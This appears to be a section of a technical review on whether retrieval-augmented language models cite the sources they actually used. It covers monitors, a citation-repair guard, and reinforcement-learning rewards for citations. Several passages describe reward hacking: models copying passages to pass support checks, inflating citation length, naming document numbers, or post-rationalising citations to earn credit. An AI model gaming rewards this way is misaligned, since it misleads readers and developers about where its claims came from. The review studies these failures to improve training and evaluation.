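The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, for Qwen2.5-14B. If a monitor flagged 40 claims at that precision, 18 flags would be right and 22 wrong. Counting each wrong flag as a loss of 1, the monitor would have a net loss of 4 if each right flag gained 1, and a net gain of 32 if each right flag gained 3.

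Whether flagging is worthwhile therefore depends on $c$, and at a precision of 0.45 it is worthwhile if a miss is more than 1.2 times as bad as a false flag. Treating the two errors as equally bad seems too strict, since a false flag only sends a reader to check a good source. When a miss counted three times as much as a false flag, flagging reduced the weighted error total by 32 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, by 3 to 7 percent for two other models and not at all for the remaining three. The largest reduction, 46 percent, required a ratio of five to one and flags on 35 percent of the claims, which is more warnings than many readers would tolerate.

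Precision also falls when a smaller share of claims comes from memory. The 0.45 figure appears to come from a set that left out the conflict-flagged answers, so that one claim in five was from memory. With the same ability to rank claims, precision would be about 0.33 if 13.3 percent of claims were from memory, and about 0.23 at the 8.5 percent found for near dates. The rate in ordinary, unedited answers is unknown.

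For now, an operator is better off rerunning a sample of answers. Each value substitution requires generating one extra answer, and testing a few hundred claims a month would give a failure rate with a confidence interval narrow enough to be useful. The operator can repeat the test whenever the model, prompt or retriever changes. The test cannot identify which individual citations to distrust, but the available monitors cannot do that reliably either.

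### What internal analysis adds

The operator of an open model can also examine its internal values. Van Dort and Heuss did this with Llama-3.1-8B and found that it seemed to choose citations by matching names.

Van Dort and Heuss found no single component that controls whether the model cites. Many parts of the network contribute, and the behaviour is easier to disrupt than to produce. Corrupting one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, removed more than 60 percent of the model's preference for citing. Restoring any single head typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent.

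Adjusting the relevant components also changed how readily the model cited documents. Weakening them removed 9 of 13 citations to documents that did not answer the question. Across the full question set, strengthening them produced more correct citations when the document was relevant, but also slightly more wrong ones when it was not. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, strengthening them by 20 percent raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1 to 2.4 percent, so nearly all answers still failed to do so.

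These interventions adjust the model's tendency to cite, but they don't ensure that it cites the sources it used. They also don't show where a claim came from. Attention and other internal values may still contain information about a claim's origin that the output probabilities lack, but Abbas and colleagues did not test any method that reads these internal values.

### Moving or marking unsupported citations

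Some citation failures can be repaired without knowing where a claim came from. Goo and colleagues built a guard that processes each cited sentence after the system has written its answer:

1. A support checker scores the claim against the cited passage.
2. If the score is too low, a keyword-based ranker picks the most similar of the other retrieved passages.
3. The checker tests that passage. If it supports the claim, the guard moves the citation there and leaves the sentence unchanged.
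4. Otherwise, the guard marks the citation as unverified, so that a person can review it.

The checker in step 3 is essential because a passage that contradicts a claim can share as many words with the claim as a passage that supports it.

Goo and colleagues tested the ranker on 1,375 questions about research papers for which people had labelled the supporting passage. The ranker put that passage first 69 percent of the time, against 3 percent for a random choice. Four open language models scored between 51 and 76 percent. When the answer and passage shared many words, the ranker matched the best type of model at 88 percent. In the quarter of cases with the fewest shared words, the ranker scored 31 percent and the language model scored 53 percent.

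Repair helped less on real answers than one would expect from these figures. Most of the truly unsupported citations had no better source among the retrieved passages, so the guard could only mark them.

The cut-off in step 2 comes from a method called conformal calibration. The operator collects $n$ citations that people have labelled unsupported, scores them and sorts the scores from low to high. To catch a share $1 - \alpha$ of unsupported citations, the cut-off is the score in position

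$$k = \lceil (n + 1)(1 - \alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90 percent, the cut-off is the 90th lowest score. A new unsupported citation from the same population has at least a 90 percent chance of scoring at or below it, averaged over possible calibration samples. This cut-off includes a small correction to the simple percentile, which matters when labels are scarce. With 25 labelled citations, the simple percentile caught 85 percent of unsupported citations and the corrected cut-off caught 92 percent.

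The guarantee fails if the labelled examples are easier than the citations the guard will check, which is why the same cut-off missed most of the subtler mismatches in SciFact. Calibrating on labelled mistakes from the deployed system restores the guarantee but sends more good citations for review. When calibrated on the easy examples, the guard flagged about 3 percent of citations from OpenScholar and 6 percent from PaperQA2, another system that answers questions from scientific papers.

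Even with a perfect checker, the guard would leave some things unknown:

| Answer | Passages | Guard's action | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Completed in 1889 [2]." | Unedited | Moves the citation to [1] or [3] | Whether either passage influenced the answer |
| "Completed in 1889 [1]." | Unedited | Accepts it | Whether the date came from memory |
| "Completed in 1889 [1]." | Edited to 1893 | Marks it unverified | Whether the source or the answer is wrong |
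| "Completed in 1893 [1]." | Edited to 1893 | Accepts it | That the date is false |

A citation that the guard has moved, like a restored one, can be correct but post-rationalised. Moving it can also hide a warning sign, because a model that cites a passage about height and lifts for a date might have taken the date from memory. Operators should log the original citations and run the tests both with and without the guard. If a planted phrase leads the model to cite [5] instead of [1], the guard may change the citation back to [1], so the reader sees the correct citation even though the model failed.

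Other tools, such as *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), check whether a citation matches the one a human author would give for the same text. *CiteGuard* reached 68.1 percent accuracy on a benchmark where people reached 69.2 percent. Matching an author's choice is useful for scientific writing, but it also doesn't show whether a model used the source.

### Search agents trained on correct answers

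Training might prevent some citation failures. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of search agents often reward correct final answers, which software can check against a reference. A model trained this way might learn to read the retrieved passages more carefully, and its citations might improve as a side effect.

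Khan and Bhuyan tested this by comparing the three search agents in their planted-phrase experiment (Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search) with the agents' base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the base model's attributable rate, then each agent's rate minus the base model's. A negative number means that fewer citations followed the planted words after training.

| Dataset | Base model's rate | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
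|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | −1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | +4.3 | −1.6 | +3.1 |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | −0.9 | −1.2 | +3.8 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | +1.3 | +0.8 | +3.0 |

No agent improved significantly on any dataset. R-Search was worse on all four, but only the RAGTruth difference was significant (95 percent interval 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points). That result weakened when Khan and Bhuyan scored citations more loosely or planted the phrase in a passage from another question, so it needs repeating.

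The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, an improvement of that size would halve the failure rate, so the experiment could have missed a smaller but worthwhile gain. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, for example, the interval runs from −6.9 to +4.2. On RAGTruth, a 7-point improvement is impossible because the base rate is only 2.9 percent. But the intervals there are much narrower and exclude a fall of more than about 0.7 points for any agent.

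The lack of improvement is unsurprising given how the agents were rewarded. Search-R1 and ReSearch received no reward for citing the right passage, and R-Search's additional reward was for steps in its search. An agent could answer correctly, cite the wrong source and still receive full credit. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the agents also had extra training on retrieval data. Testing a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning would help separate the two effects.

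### Rewards for citation quality

Some newer training methods reward citations, though often for something other than whether the model used the source. *DR Tulu* (2025), on training research agents, describes a reward that combines a language model's judgement of whether the cited text supports the claim with the share of citations that point to text the agent retrieved. *MCite-RL* (2026), on documents in image form, rewards a model for citing the region that contains the known evidence. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to recover the citation a published author chose. Under all three rewards, a model that already knew the answer and found a suitable source afterwards could earn full credit.

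Rewarding a model for supported sentences can also encourage copying. According to *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), a model can raise its score by copying sentences from the passages, since a copied sentence is almost certain to pass a support check. The paper proposes crediting a sentence only if it is supported by the passages, is not copied and adds something beyond the question. Two language models compared whole answers from before and after training. They preferred none of the models trained with the usual rewards to the original. They rated the model trained with the new reward about as good as the original and better than the others.

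A copied sentence with a citation to its source is probably faithful, because the words came from there. But copying is poor writing, so a system can do well on every citation test and still give poor answers.

#### Training on necessity and sufficiency

SelfCite comes closer to rewarding a model for citing the text it used. Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to cite individual sentences. For each statement, the model generated ten sets of citations, and the software kept the set with the highest combined score for necessity and sufficiency. The researchers then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions and no human labels.

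| Method | Citation $F_1$ |
|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten sets | 77.5 |
| Training on the chosen sets | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |

Training barely changed the correctness of the answers (69.6 before, 69.8 after).

The first attempt at training went wrong because the highest-scoring citations tended to be slightly longer, so the model learned to cite more text. On HotpotQA, $F_1$ fell from 64.1 to 60.5, and the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens. (The lengths are averages over all five datasets.) Chuang and colleagues fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the highest-scoring ones. $F_1$ then rose to 71.5, with citations averaging 105.7 tokens. Training on too many examples (8,000) brought the problem back, with an $F_1$ of 64.4 and an average citation of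 195.2 tokens.

The reward depends on the model's use of the text, but the $F_1$ scores are based on GPT-4o's judgement of whether the cited sentences support each statement. The results therefore show that a reward based on use can improve support, but not whether the trained model's citations are more faithful. Because the method keeps the statement fixed and changes only the citation, it can teach a model to cite the text that made a statement probable, but not to rely on that text when writing the statement.

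#### Training answers to depend on the documents

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward the answer itself for depending on a document. They calculate the log-probability of an answer $y$ with all the retrieved documents $D$, then remove each of the supporting documents $D^+$ in turn and keep the largest drop:

$$\mathcal{E}(y) = \log p(y \mid q, D) - \min_{d \in D^+} \log p(y \mid q, D \setminus \{d\})$$

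Here $q$ is the question. If $\mathcal{E}(y)$ exceeds a threshold, the reward is $\mathcal{E}(y)/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Otherwise, the reward is zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{T}$ reduces the advantage of long answers.

This reward alone could teach a model to repeat a document's errors, which Tan and colleagues call being "faithfully wrong". They therefore also tried multiplying the reward by a correctness score, so that it is zero for wrong answers.

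They trained two Qwen3 models and tested them on PRGB, a benchmark that uses placeholders to prevent models from answering from memory. In every comparison, the model trained with the new reward scored more than 3 points higher than its counterpart trained without it. This is good evidence that the reward teaches models to extract information from documents. However, because PRGB rules out answering from memory, it cannot show whether a model relies on its memory or the documents when both contain the answer.

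Like leave-one-out scores, the formula gives almost no credit to an answer that relies on redundant passages. It also gives almost no credit when the model can already produce the date without the documents. Removing all the supporting documents together would solve the first problem but not the second.

The reward may also favour naming a document over using it. Tan and colleagues found that document numbers in an answer consistently received high scores. A model is unlikely to write "document 2" when the prompt has no document 2, so the number would probably score well even if the rest of the answer came from memory.

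#### Rewarding resistance to planted phrases

Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planted-phrase test in training. The software would copy a few words of each answer into an uncited passage, run the model again and penalise the model if the citation moved. This method needs no judge and targets citations directly, but they have not tried it. If the phrase always came at the end of the passage, as in their tests, a model might learn to ignore the last few words.

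Anyone who trains on an edit should therefore test with a different one. For a model trained on planted phrases, the tester could put the copied words in the middle of a passage and also run value substitution. For a model trained with SelfCite's or CTRL-RAG's reward, which both depend on deletion, value substitution and planted phrases would both be new tests. Running these tests before and after training, with the same questions and passages, would show whether the model's citations had become more faithful or it had only learned to earn the reward.
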